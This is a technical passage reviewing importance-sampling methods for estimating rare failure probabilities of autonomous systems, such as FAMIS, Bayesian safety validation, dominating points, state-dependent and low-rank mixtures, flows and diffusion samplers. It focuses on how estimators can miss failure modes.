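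The training objective combines the forward and reverse KL divergences and subtracts a repulsion term. For each component, this term measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the component and the whole mixture,

½ KL(qₖ ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (qₖ + q)/2.

The repulsion term is zero when a component is identical to the mixture, so training favors components that differ. For two equally weighted components that do not overlap, the term is 0.216 for each, however far apart they are. Repulsion therefore discourages duplicates but does not indicate where a missing mode is, which has to be learned from the runs.

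### A test with four regions

Helal and Elvira tested FAMIS on a system with two standard normal disturbances that fails when |x₁x₂| ≥ 10. It has four equal modes and a failure probability of 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. Training took 700 rounds, and the estimate used 2,000 new runs. The last column gives the relative standard error of plain Monte Carlo with the same total number of runs.

| Runs per round | Total runs | Error, 2 components | Error, 4 components | Plain Monte Carlo |
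|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37,000 | 0.510 | 0.033 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 72,000 | 0.491 | 0.021 | 1.13 |
| 500 | 352,000 | 0.420 | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 702,000 | 0.381 | 0.014 | 0.36 |

With 1,000 runs per round, the relative root-mean-square error is 0.381 for the mixture with two components and 0.014 for the one with four. Using twenty times as many runs per round barely improves the two-component estimate, and at the largest budget it is no better than plain Monte Carlo.

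The training data for the mixture with two components probably contained all four failure modes, but the mixture had too few components to fit them. A Cauchy distribution with scale 1 puts 13% of its draws in this failure region, so even if only 5% of the 700,000 training runs were exploratory, they would include more than a thousand failures in every mode. Helal and Elvira say that the number of components is easy to choose when the number of failure modes is known, but a tester looking for unknown modes does not have that number.

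The final estimate makes this more dangerous because it drops the exploratory component. All 2,000 runs come from the learned mixture, so nothing bounds the weights, and a low estimate can come with a small reported error. Keeping a defensive component in the final mixture would bound the weights. The tester can also check for lost modes without new simulations by evaluating the final density at every failure from training. If this density is tiny compared with the nominal density across a group of failures, the mixture has lost that mode.

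FAMIS also uses most of its runs for training, which is worthwhile only when failures are rare enough. Another test, with four branches, has a much larger failure probability of 0.029. With 702,000 runs, a four-component FAMIS had an error of 2.6%, while plain Monte Carlo would have had an error of 0.7%.

The method did much better in a test where one disturbance controls the spread of all the others and the failure region is a sphere in the tail. With 51 disturbances and 72,000 runs, its estimates averaged 1.36 × 10⁻⁵, against a true value of 1.37 × 10⁻⁵. REIN, an earlier method, averaged 3.03 × 10⁻⁶ with a spread of only 3%. Helal and Elvira attribute such results to consistently sampling the wrong part of the failure region. Because this test has only one failure region, it shows that the flow is flexible but not that the method can find separate modes.

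### Surrogate models and Bayesian safety validation

A surrogate is a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of a simulation from earlier runs. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives both a predicted score m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for the uncertainty of that prediction. The predicted chance of failure at x is

π(x) = Φ(−m(x)/s(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Evaluating the surrogate takes almost no time, so the tester can examine millions of disturbances and simulate only the most informative ones.

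*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method of this kind, which works even when a simulation returns only pass or fail. Each round simulates three disturbances, one chosen by each of three rules. The exploration rule picks a point where the surrogate is uncertain, the boundary rule picks one near the predicted edge of the failure region, and the sampling rule draws a likely disturbance from the predicted failure region. The exploration and boundary rules favour likely disturbances at first, but this preference gradually fades so that the search can eventually cover the whole space.

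Moss and colleagues tested each rule's contribution on a system with two square failure regions, one less likely than the other. They gave each version of the method 90 runs and repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Rules used | Runs that failed | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 0.04 |
| Boundary only | 41% | 0.94 |
| Sampling only | 71% | 0.22 |
| All three | 30% | 0.04 |

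The sampling rule found by far the most failures, but its estimate was off by 22%. Exploration found the fewest failures and was one of the two most accurate versions. Moss and colleagues explain that boundary refinement needs exploration because it otherwise concentrates on a single failure mode.

They then applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The disturbances were the approach angle and the distance to the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 were failures, whereas plain Monte Carlo would have produced about six. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, but there was no true value to compare it with.

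For systems without internal randomness, this estimate comes from the surrogate alone. After the last round, the method takes a 500 by 500 grid and adds up the nominal probability of every point where the surrogate predicts failure. The estimate uses no importance weights from real runs, so it omits any mode that the surrogate misses.

### How surrogate error hides a mode

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the surrogate to build a proposal for real runs. The method takes ten million nominal disturbances without simulating them, weights each by π(x)^0.97, and smooths the weighted points into a density. It draws a small batch of runs from this density, refits the Gaussian process and repeats. The runs both train the surrogate and count towards the estimate.

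The surrogate can hide a failure mode if it is confidently wrong. Suppose it predicts a score of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in a region where the system really fails. The predicted chance of failure is Φ(−6), or one in a billion, so the proposal places almost no runs there and the mistake can persist. Renganathan and Booth lower the exponent from 1 to 0.97 to guard against errors of this kind, but here that only raises the weight from 1.0 to 1.8 in a billion. A mode can also be missed because the sample is too small, since ten million disturbances would probably include none from a mode with a probability of 10⁻⁸.

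Their main protection is to draw some runs from the nominal distribution. In round n, its share is

ηₙ = min{1, 0.3n^(−γ)}, with γ between 0 and 1.

This share shrinks to zero, but so slowly that its sum over all rounds is infinite. Nominal draws therefore never stop, and they eventually reach every part of the space, but this can take a very long time. With γ = 0.5 and batches of five, 100 rounds include about 28 nominal runs. To have a 95% chance of hitting the left mode of the running example through nominal runs alone, the tester would need about 90 million runs in total, compared with 13,000 for plain Monte Carlo. In practice, the method depends on the surrogate to find modes much sooner.

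Renganathan and Booth prove that the proposal converges to the failure distribution as the number of rounds grows. The theorem requires a bounded space on which the nominal density stays above some positive number. It also assumes that the surrogate's average error goes to zero, which requires the surrogate to eventually capture every mode. The proof therefore shows that a good surrogate leads to a good proposal, but doesn't guarantee that the method will find every mode.

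The method's best estimator can make a missed mode harder to notice. It splits the failure probability into two parts:

μ = (probability that the surrogate predicts failure) + (correction for wrong predictions).

A very large number of surrogate evaluations gives the prediction part almost exactly, and real runs supply the correction. Suppose the surrogate in the running example predicts the right-hand mode correctly but predicts that everything on the left is safe. If no real run has landed in the left mode, every prediction matches its run, so the correction is zero. The tester gets 0.00135 with a standard error close to zero, although the estimate is still 15% too low.

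The proof that this estimator is unbiased assumes a fixed surrogate, but the method fits the surrogate to the same runs that are meant to correct its errors. A Gaussian process without a noise term reproduces the results of those runs exactly, so only runs drawn since the latest refit can reveal a wrong prediction. A tester can avoid the problem by freezing the surrogate and drawing new runs for the correction.

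The method worked well on smooth test functions. One function has four separate failure regions, and the five starting runs missed three of them. The method found all four within 45 runs, and its estimates settled after about 100 runs for a failure probability of 0.002 and about 200 for 9.1 × 10⁻⁵. For a steel shaft with five random inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, it needed fewer than 100 runs. The method needed far fewer runs than niching or FAMIS, but no test had more than five random inputs. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that Gaussian processes and density smoothing scale poorly with dimension, and that abrupt changes in the score may slow convergence. A controller that switches between climbing and descending can produce such changes.

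### Searching for every dominating point

Sampling can never prove that no mode is left, but optimisation sometimes can. For standard normal disturbances, a set of failures a₁, …, a_K is a set of dominating points if every failure x satisfies

aₖ · x ≥ |aₖ|²

for at least one of them. This is Lam's condition with several points in place of one: each failure lies on or beyond the perpendicular plane through some aₖ. A proposal centred on aₖ with standard deviation 1 gives such a failure the weight

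p(x)/qₖ(x) = exp(−aₖ · x + |aₖ|²/2) ≤ exp(−|aₖ|²/2).

In a mixture where component k has share αₖ, the weight is at most exp(−|aₖ|²/2)/αₖ. If the set of dominating points is complete, the weight of every failure is therefore bounded, including those that nobody has simulated.

The tester can find the points one at a time:

1. Find the failure closest to the origin and call it a₁.
2. Exclude everything on or beyond the plane through a₁.
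3. Find the closest remaining failure, exclude everything beyond its plane, and repeat until no failures remain.

In the running example, the closest failure is 3, which excludes everything from 3 upwards. The closest remaining failure is −3.5, and after that no failures remain. The set is complete only if the solver finds the true minimum each time and finishes by proving that no failures remain, rather than stopping without an answer. The number of points can be large, as it was for the digit classifier that Bai and colleagues tested. A ring-shaped failure region has infinitely many, because each plane touches the inner edge at a single point.

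A black-box simulator provides no formula for the solver to use. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Deep-PrAE; Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a neural network, trained on a first batch of simulations to separate failures from safe runs. Because the network is piecewise linear, an integer-programming solver can search its predicted failure region exactly. The proposal is a mixture with one Gaussian centred on each dominating point of that region.

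This search is complete only for the region where the network predicts failure, which may not contain every real failure. To make sure that no failures are missed, Deep-PrAE assumes monotonicity, meaning that increasing any coordinate of a disturbance never turns a failure into a safe run. Each safe run then proves that every disturbance that is no larger in any coordinate is also safe. If the predicted region includes everything that the safe runs have not ruled out, it must contain all the failures, so Deep-PrAE can also give an upper bound on μ. A system that fails when either x₁ or x₂ exceeds 4 satisfies the assumption and has two modes. The running example violates the assumption because it fails at −4 and is safe at 0, and so does a pendulum that can fall both ways.

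### Sum-of-squares proofs

Hammond, Crespo and Montomoli (2023), in *Failure domain analysis using Sliced-Normal distributions*, search for all the peaks of the failure distribution when the system has an explicit formula. Their nominal density is proportional to exp(−φ(x)/2), where φ is a polynomial, so the most likely failure point is the one with the smallest φ. After finding it, they exclude a small sphere around it and search again. If the next solution lies on the surface of a sphere, they enlarge that sphere by a quarter and repeat the search. When a solution lies on none of the spheres, they record it as a new peak.

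An ordinary gradient-based solver can miss a peak in this search, which would make the estimate too low. If the severity scores are also polynomials, the tester can instead look for a proof that no failure has a smaller φ than the solution found. The proof consists of writing a polynomial as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. For the left mode of the running example, φ(x) = x², and failures satisfy x + 3.5 ≤ 0. The identity

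x² − 12.25 = (x + 3.5)² − 7(x + 3.5)

proves that no failure on the left is closer to the origin than −3.5. The square is never negative, and −7(x + 3.5) is not negative for any of these failures. A solver can find identities of this kind by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation without false local minima. It has to treat each safety requirement separately, because the union of several failure regions does not fit the required form.

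The proof covers each search step, but the full procedure can still miss modes in two ways. A sphere that starts too large or grows too fast can cover a nearby peak. Hammond and colleagues also stop the search when a new peak has less than 1% of the highest peak's density. In the running example, a left mode just below this cutoff would begin at about −4.3 and account for only 0.7% of the failure probability. With more disturbances, a broad mode with a low peak can account for much more. Their claim that the method is guaranteed to include low-probability modes is therefore too strong.

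For the estimate, they centre a Gaussian on each peak and make its share of the mixture proportional to the nominal density at that peak. In the running example, this would give shares of 84% and 16%, very close to the best ones, but in general these shares don't account for how wide each mode is.

The search found five peaks in four seconds on a laptop for a system with two disturbances, four failure branches and a failure probability of 0.021. The gradient-based solver and the sum-of-squares method found the same five. The resulting mixture needed about a hundredth as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. For a system with seven disturbances and 15 requirements, the search took just under three minutes.

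A driving simulator has no polynomial score, so a tester would first have to fit one to simulation results. The sum-of-squares proof would then apply only to the fitted polynomial, so it would not reveal a failure mode that the polynomial does not capture.

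## Long simulations and many disturbances

Most of the systems in the last section had only a few disturbances, but a control policy runs for many time steps, with new disturbances at each one. An aircraft with six noisy sensor readings at each of 200 steps has 1,200 disturbances. This makes mixture proposals harder to use. Importance weights multiply from step to step, so small mismatches in the proposal compound. Each component also has many more widths and correlations to estimate from the same number of runs.

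### How weights grow over time

Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at step t, such as the pendulum's angle and angular speed. The nominal density of that step's disturbance is d(xₜ|sₜ), and the proposal draws it from q(xₜ|sₜ) instead. Everything else in the simulator cancels, so the weight of a run with T steps is

w = ∏ₜ d(xₜ|sₜ)/q(xₜ|sₜ).

Suppose every disturbance is standard normal and the proposal shifts its mean by a constant θ. The weight of one step is exp(θ²/2 − θx), and its second moment is

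∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx = exp(θ²) ∫ (1/√(2π)) exp(−(x + θ)²/2) dx = exp(θ²).

The steps are independent, so the second moments multiply:

E[w²] = exp(Tθ²).

With a shift of half a standard deviation, this is about 150 after 20 steps and 5 × 10²¹ after 200. The average weight stays at 1, but a typical weight is only about exp(−Tθ²/2), or 10⁻¹¹ after 200 steps. A few enormous weights bring the average up to 1, and a sample will usually contain none of them. QuantEcon's *Computing Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* shows the same effect with beta distributions.

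This growth does not always harm the estimate, because only runs that fail contribute to it. Suppose a simplified pendulum has 20 standard normal torques and falls if their sum is above 19.1 or below −19.1. Its failure probability is 1.95 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as the real pendulum's. If the tester shifts every torque by 0.955, the average sum is exactly 19.1 and half of the runs fall to the right. None of those falls has a weight above 0.00011, and 10,000 runs estimate the probability of a fall to the right with a relative standard error of 2.2%.

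Falls to the left occur with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ per run and add 42 million to the second moment. The tester's estimate is therefore half the true failure probability, with a small reported error.

Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, proves a general version for independent draws that take finitely many values. If the proposal is the same at every draw and a mode's most likely pattern is far from it, that mode's relative variance grows exponentially with the number of draws. In one test, each draw had four equally likely values, and the rare event was that any one value made up at least half of the sample. A proposal tilted towards one value gave an estimate that was a quarter of the true probability. A mixture of four proposals, each tilted towards a different value for the whole sample, stayed within 2% of the true probability.

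The tester should also stop shifting disturbances once they can no longer affect the outcome. If the pendulum falls at step 12 and the proposal keeps shifting by 0.955, the last eight steps multiply the second moment by about 1,500. Ending the run at the failure avoids this. *Efficient Rare-event Simulation for Perpetuities* (2012) extends the idea by switching off importance sampling in any state where it could build up a large weight.

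### One choice per run or one choice per step

A mixture can enter a long simulation in two ways. The tester can pick one component at the start and use it for the whole run, which gives the density

Σₖ αₖ ∏ₜ qₖ(xₜ|sₜ).

Alternatively, the tester can pick a component afresh at every step, which gives

∏ₜ Σₖ αₖ qₖ(xₜ|sₜ).

The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the product, but they describe very different tests. One example is the simplified pendulum with two equal components, one shifting torques 0.955 to the right and the other 0.955 to the left.

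| | One choice per run | New choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that use one component throughout | All | 2 per million |
| Runs that fail | 50% | 0.19% |
| Runs needed for a relative standard error of 10% | 480 | More than 500,000 |
| Upper bound on the weight with a 10% nominal share | 10 | 10²⁰ |

If we choose a component again at every step, the chance of picking the same one all 20 times is 2 × (1/2)²⁰, and in most runs the pushes to the left and right largely cancel. This method is still better than plain Monte Carlo, which needs about five million runs, but it loses most of the benefit of knowing both modes.

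The defensive component has the same problem. If 10% of whole runs are nominal, no weight exceeds 10. If each step instead has a 10% chance of being nominal, the bound of 10 applies to each step's weight, so the bound for a 20-step run is 10²⁰. Only one such run in 10²⁰ would use the nominal component at every step.

If a mixture component is chosen only once per run, the mixture needs a component for every important failure pattern, and there may be too many. Song and Fellouris (2025), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Wrong Exit Probabilities over Combinatorially Many Rare Regions*, study a random walk in d dimensions that can leave through any of 2ᵈ − 1 wrong regions, which is more than 10¹² regions when d = 40. A controller that makes 40 two-way choices could have as many dangerous sequences of decisions.

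Song and Fellouris prove that a mixture of tilted proposals is efficient for very rare events only if it includes the tilt for every region that ties for most likely. If the number of tied regions grows exponentially, no practical mixture of this kind is efficient. When few regions tie, one extra component can often control the variance from many of the less likely regions, and they use this to build much smaller mixtures for three problems.

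### Letting the proposal depend on the state

The simplified pendulum shows how a proposal can keep pushing one way without remembering an initial choice. Suppose the tester uses the mixture with one choice per run, and an observer sees the torques but not which component produced them. If the torques so far add up to S, the odds that the run came from the right-hand component are exp(2 × 0.955 × S) to 1. At S = 2, long before a fall, this component is already 98% likely. The average of the next torque, given the ones so far, is

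0.955 tanh(0.955 S),

which depends only on S, the state of this system. A single Gaussian with this mean pushes right when the pendulum leans right and left when it leans left. It has only one peak at each step, but over a whole run it produces both kinds of fall.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, use the ideal proposal of this kind. Let h(s) be the probability of eventually failing from state s, and suppose that the disturbance x fully determines the next state s′. The ideal proposal is

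q*(x|s) = d(x|s) h(s′)/h(s).

The weight of one step is then h(s)/h(s′), and over a run that fails the product is

[h(s₁)/h(s₂)] × [h(s₂)/h(s₃)] × … = h(s₁),

because every intermediate term cancels and h equals 1 after a failure. Every run from the same starting state therefore has the same weight, the true failure probability, and the variance is zero. The state has to include the time left and whether the system has already failed. The tester does not know h, so the proposal has to be learned.

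### The method of Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer

To learn such a proposal, Delecki and colleagues use a Gaussian whose mean and covariance are the outputs of two small neural networks. The networks take the current state as input and start close to the nominal distribution. The method keeps a set of runs that gradually moves towards the failure distribution:

1. Simulate one new run from the current proposal for each run in the set.
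2. Compute a smoothed weight for each run, its importance weight times a logistic function that rises from near 0 for safe runs to near 1 for severe failures.
3. Replace the old run with the new one with probability min(1, new weight/old weight).
4. Train the networks to make the runs in the set more probable, and repeat.

After a fixed number of rounds, the estimate averages over all the runs, each with the ordinary importance weight from its own round.

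The replacement rule helps to protect a failure mode that the proposal rarely samples. In the two-sided example with boundaries at 3 and −3.5, a proposal centred at 3 gives a failure at the left boundary a weight of 3.27 million and one at the right boundary a weight of 0.011. A new right-hand failure replaces a left-hand failure in the set with a probability of only about three in a billion, so the left-hand failure stays in the training data until the proposal produces such failures more often. The rule cannot protect a mode whose failures have never entered the set.

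Delecki and colleagues tested the method on four systems:

| System | What the disturbances change | Disturbances × steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Torque | 1 × 20 | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Car at a crosswalk | Pedestrian's acceleration, and the position and speed that the car perceives | 5 × 100 | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Vertical speed of the other aircraft | 1 × 40 | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ |
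| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Sensed orientation and angular velocity | 6 × 200 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ |

They ran ten trials of each method, with 50,000 runs per trial. The baselines were plain Monte Carlo, a cross-entropy method with the same proposal in every state, and the 2022 reinforcement learning method of Corso, Kim and colleagues. The next table gives the average relative error and its spread across the trials.

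| System | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −0.39 ± 0.99 | −0.54 ± 0.05 | −0.41 ± 0.28 | −0.04 ± 0.06 |
| Crosswalk | 0.15 ± 0.36 | −0.22 ± 0.11 | −0.26 ± 0.55 | −0.02 ± 0.13 |
| Collision avoidance | 0.30 ± 0.55 | −0.18 ± 0.50 | −0.91 ± 0.10 | −0.05 ± 0.27 |
| F-16 | 0.39 ± 0.88 | 0.63 ± 1.75 | −0.91 ± 0.45 | 0.06 ± 0.10 |

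On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method sampled torques that all pushed the same way. Its estimates were about half the true value and agreed closely with one another, as one would expect from a proposal that finds only one of two equally likely falls. On collision avoidance, it favoured encounters in which the other aircraft stayed below, while the new method sampled both sides.

On the F-16, the new proposal increased the error in the sensed roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre and caused more crashes. A proposal that ignores the state cannot time a disturbance this way.

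The new method's advantage over plain Monte Carlo varies a lot between problems. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 14 million runs, or 280 times as many, to match the new method's 6% spread on the pendulum. On collision avoidance, where the spread is 27%, it would need only about 12 times as many. These ratios are rough because they come from ten trials. The reference values are also uncertain because they come from ten million plain Monte Carlo runs. Those runs would include about 196 pendulum failures, which gives the pendulum reference value a relative standard error of 7%, so an average error of −4% is too small to distinguish from zero.

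### When the state does not separate the modes

A proposal that can represent both falls may still learn only one during training. Corso, Kim and colleagues had already used a state-dependent Gaussian on the same pendulum, also with ten trials of 50,000 runs. With a single proposal, the relative error was −0.51 ± 0.02, so it appears to have learned only one fall. The difference probably comes from the fitting, because they trained on importance-weighted failures sampled from the latest proposal, and those samples include no failures from a mode that the proposal neglects.

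To fix this, they trained several state-dependent proposals and combined them with deterministic-mixture weights. They assigned each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it, and trained each proposal only on the runs assigned to it. With two proposals, each specialised in a different fall, and the error dropped to −0.04 ± 0.12. With four, the error was 0.02 ± 0.27. Adding a nominal defensive component did not help in these tests. At this failure probability, 5,000 nominal runs would produce only about 0.1 failures on average.

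Some systems need several proposals because one Gaussian per state cannot represent both failure modes. Suppose a single gust decides the outcome, and a large gust in either direction causes a failure from the same state. The two modes separate only after the gust, so a single Gaussian has to cover both directions. A mixture at that step would work well because the outcome depends on only one gust.

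Modes can also depend on information missing from the state. For example, a car's perception software may store the position where it last detected a pedestrian. If the proposal depends only on the true positions, it can't distinguish two runs that have the same positions but need opposite sensor errors to end in a collision. The tester can add the software's memory to the state if the simulator exposes it. If the system is a black box, a mixture with one choice per run still works, because it fixes the component before the run begins.

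Corso, Kim and colleagues report that their methods failed in early experiments with many disturbances per step. A proposal that depends on the state breaks a long simulation into short pieces, but each piece can still be hard to model.

### Low-rank mixtures

Another approach treats the whole run as one long list of disturbances and simplifies the mixture components. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, tested this on an F-16 with 202 disturbances, which changed its initial roll and pitch and made its roll and pitch sensors drift. The aircraft could fail by hitting the ground or by stalling.

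A full covariance matrix for 202 disturbances has 20,503 distinct entries. Kruse and colleagues used eight components and 10,000 runs per round, and the cross-entropy method kept the most severe 20%, which leaves about 250 runs for each component. If these runs were independent and equally weighted, the smallest fitted variance would be about 1% of the true one by chance alone. A Gaussian that narrow makes the variance of the importance sampling estimate infinite.

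Kruse and colleagues avoid this by giving each component the covariance

C = σ²I + WWᵀ,

where W has 202 rows and eight columns. The eight columns describe the directions in which the disturbances vary most, and the single number σ² describes the variance in all the others. Each component then needs about 1,600 numbers for its covariance. The method estimates σ² from nearly 200 directions at once, so chance can no longer make one of them look far too narrow. The expectation-maximisation updates still have explicit formulas, and the density is easy to compute.

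They repeated each test 50 times. The table gives the relative errors of the cross-entropy versions:

| System | Disturbances | Full covariance | Low-rank covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal modes | 40 | −0.997 ± 0.006 | −0.024 ± 0.018 |
| Oscillator with two modes | 200 | −0.999 ± 0.000 | 0.004 ± 0.031 |
| F-16 | 202 | −0.999 ± 0.000 | −0.492 ± 0.624 |

Missing modes cannot explain all of the error in the estimates made with full covariances. In the first system, an estimate that accurately covered only one of the four modes would be 75% too low, but the actual estimate was 99.7% too low. The fitted components were probably too narrow even for the modes they covered.

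On the F-16, the full-covariance mixtures produced only stalls, while the low-rank ones produced both stalls and ground collisions. But the low-rank estimate of the failure probability averaged about half the true value of 6.11 × 10⁻⁴, and a version with sequential importance sampling was 64% too low. Plain Monte Carlo with the same 69,000 runs would have been more accurate, with a relative standard error of about 15%.

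The study also measured coverage, the fraction of true failures with at least one generated sample nearby. On the F-16, the full-covariance mixtures missed the ground collisions but still had higher coverage than the low-rank ones. Kruse and colleagues computed coverage from the disturbances rather than the flight paths, and found the missing mode only by looking at plots of the flights. A tester should therefore check for missing modes in the outcomes as well as the inputs.

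### Searching in the latent space of a flow

A normalising flow can also make a high-dimensional distribution easier to search. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train a flow on the outcomes of ordinary simulations, such as an aircraft's final altitude and pitch. The flow converts the outcomes to points in a latent space, where the points follow a standard normal distribution. They then run importance sampling in that space and use the flow to convert the samples back into outcomes.

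The method requires a set of failures that are known or specified in advance. It converts them to latent points and draws the smallest ellipsoid around them. The search counts any point inside the ellipsoid as a failure. If the tester knows of several failure modes, each gets its own ellipsoid.

| System | Outcome variables | Search in the latent space | Search in the original space |
|---|---|---|---|
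| Mobile robot | 3 | 0.480 ± 0.075 | −0.539 ± 0.272 |
| Racing car | 8 | −0.040 ± 0.011 | −0.010 ± 0.661 |
| F-16 | 12 | −0.615 ± 0.001 | −1.000 ± 0.000 |

These are relative errors for the cross-entropy method. The latent search gives far more consistent estimates for the robot and the racing car. On the F-16, the search in the original space found almost none of the failure probability. The latent estimates differ from one another by only about 0.1% of the true value, but they are more than 60% too low. More samples would not correct this, because the trained flow replaces the simulator. The search therefore measures the probability of the ellipsoids under the flow, and any errors in the flow or the ellipsoids remain.

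Training also takes many simulations. The F-16 flow was trained on one million, which would contain about 4,300 failures at a failure probability of 0.0043. Counting those failures would estimate the probability with a relative standard error of 1.5%. The flow is more useful when the definition of failure changes later, because the tester can search it again without new simulations. Helal and Elvira's FAMIS trains a mixture of flows on disturbances and weights new simulator runs, so it doesn't rely on a fixed flow.

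### Neural bridge sampling

Two older lines of work avoid fitting a mixture. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, estimate the failure probability through a chain of distributions that lead from nominal operation to failure. With a severity score g(x) that is positive for safe runs, the unnormalised density at stage k is

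ρₖ(x) = p(x) exp(−βₖ max{g(x), 0}).

The first stage has β₀ = 0 and is the nominal distribution. As β grows, safe runs lose more and more of their probability. Let Zₖ be the integral of ρₖ, so that Z₀ = 1. After K stages,

μ = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (fraction of stage K that fails).

Each ratio is close enough to 1 to estimate from a moderate sample. The method uses samples from both neighbouring stages:

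Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = Eₖ₋₁[√(ρₖ/ρₖ₋₁)] / Eₖ[√(ρₖ₋₁/ρₖ)].

The method moves samples to the next stage by resampling them by weight and then running random walks that follow the slope of the severity score. A normalising flow makes neighbouring stages overlap more, which reduces the error of each ratio.

In theory, the computation needed for a given relative error grows roughly as the square of log μ, compared with 1/μ for plain Monte Carlo. One test simulated a rocket landing in 100 random wind gusts, with a failure probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Over ten trials, the root-mean-square error was about 10%, compared with 105% for plain Monte Carlo with the same amount of computation. In tests on two neural-network racing drivers, the errors were 48% and 35%. The racing simulator provided no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a surrogate model.

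The method produces an estimate of μ and a sample of failures. Sinha and colleagues used the sample to show that one racing driver had two distinct failure modes and the other had one. The estimate is not exactly unbiased, because each ratio divides one average by another. The error formula also assumes that the random walks mix well, but they hardly mix between separate modes. A mode's share of the final sample therefore depends on how many samples were moving towards it in the early stages, and on chance in the resampling. The error can be calculated from a single test, but the calculation will not include the effect of losing a mode.

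*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses a similar chain for failures that develop over time in a network. It splits the path to failure into more likely steps and estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it.

### Diffusion samplers

The diffusion method that Delecki and colleagues published in 2024 learns to generate failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen. A diffusion model turns random noise into a sequence of disturbances in many small steps. This one also takes a target severity score as input, so the tester can request runs that are closer to failure than any seen so far. Each round simulates the generated disturbances, lowers the score threshold so that only the worst 30% to 50% of them fall below it, and retrains the model on all the runs below the previous threshold.

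The largest test simulated an F-16 with 1,200 disturbances. The diffusion model's failures covered 98% of the true ones, compared with 34% for a cross-entropy mixture with two components. Another test simulated a lunar lander with 400 disturbances and a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. To get failures for comparison, Delecki and colleagues ran two billion ordinary simulations, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. The diffusion model needed 100,000 simulations for training. After that, 67% of its runs failed, and those failures covered 88% of the true ones. Adaptive stress testing had a higher failure rate, 91%, but its failures covered only 3% of the true ones.

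None of these figures estimates μ. The failure rate describes the trained model, and importance weights require the density of each generated run, which the study does not compute. Even a perfect sample from the failure distribution would not be enough to estimate μ, because if the aircraft met disturbances on only half as many flights, μ would halve but the distribution of failures would stay the same.

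A sample of failures can show what the modes are and, if the model generates them in the right proportions, what share of μ each one contributes. Coverage does not test those proportions, because it counts a true failure as covered whether one generated run is near it or a hundred are. Even if the proportions are wrong, the tester can use the sample to place the components of a mixture and then estimate μ from new runs.

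Diffusion models can miss modes too. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports 80% coverage for collisions between cars. Some of the missed failures were very rare runs in which the cars steered abnormally after colliding. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method missed two groups of failures that were common in the true distribution.

In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model that generates the environment and the system's behaviour together. They prove that steering the model towards failure is equivalent to importance sampling under the model's own distribution. They use it only to find failures, so it does not have to represent the tested system accurately. Estimating μ would require an accurate model, or weights that correct for its errors.

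## What a mixture estimate can certify

A tester who has frozen a mixture and drawn a new sample from it can make three claims about the failure probability μ. An estimate is a single number that is correct on average. A confidence interval is a range that should contain μ in, say, 95% of tests, and the usual interval relies on an approximation that improves with more runs. A guaranteed upper bound is a number that μ exceeds in at most 5% of tests, at the sample size the tester used and for any failure region that the stated assumptions allow. A good mixture makes the estimate very precise, but the guaranteed upper bound can still be several times higher than the estimate.

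### Why the normal interval misses unseen modes

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It relies on the estimate being normally distributed and the sample variance being close to the true one, although Elvira and Martino note that estimating the variance is usually harder than the original problem. In the running example, the tester who knows only about the right mode uses 9,000 runs centred at 3 and 1,000 nominal runs. In 79% of tests no run fails on the left, and the interval is about 0.00130 to 0.00140, which excludes the true value, μ = 0.00158. If one run fails on the left, the interval widens to 0.0004 to 0.0043 and includes μ. The 95% interval therefore contains μ in only 21% of tests.

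Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved a general version for a single proposal without nominal runs. Their system fails when a standard normal disturbance is above γ or below −kγ, and the proposal is centred at γ. In the running example, γ is 3 and k is about 1.17. If γ grows and the number of runs grows as a power of γ, the estimate settles on the probability of the right mode alone. The relative second moment that the tester calculates from the sample grows only in proportion to γ, while the true one grows exponentially. This exponential growth requires k to be less than 3. At k = 3, which would put the left boundary at −9 in the running example, the two modes would contribute equally to the second moment.

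The normal interval can fail even without weights. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, studied intervals for plain Monte Carlo. With a known variance, the error in the confidence level of a one-sided normal bound is at most

0.4748/√(nμ(1 − μ)).

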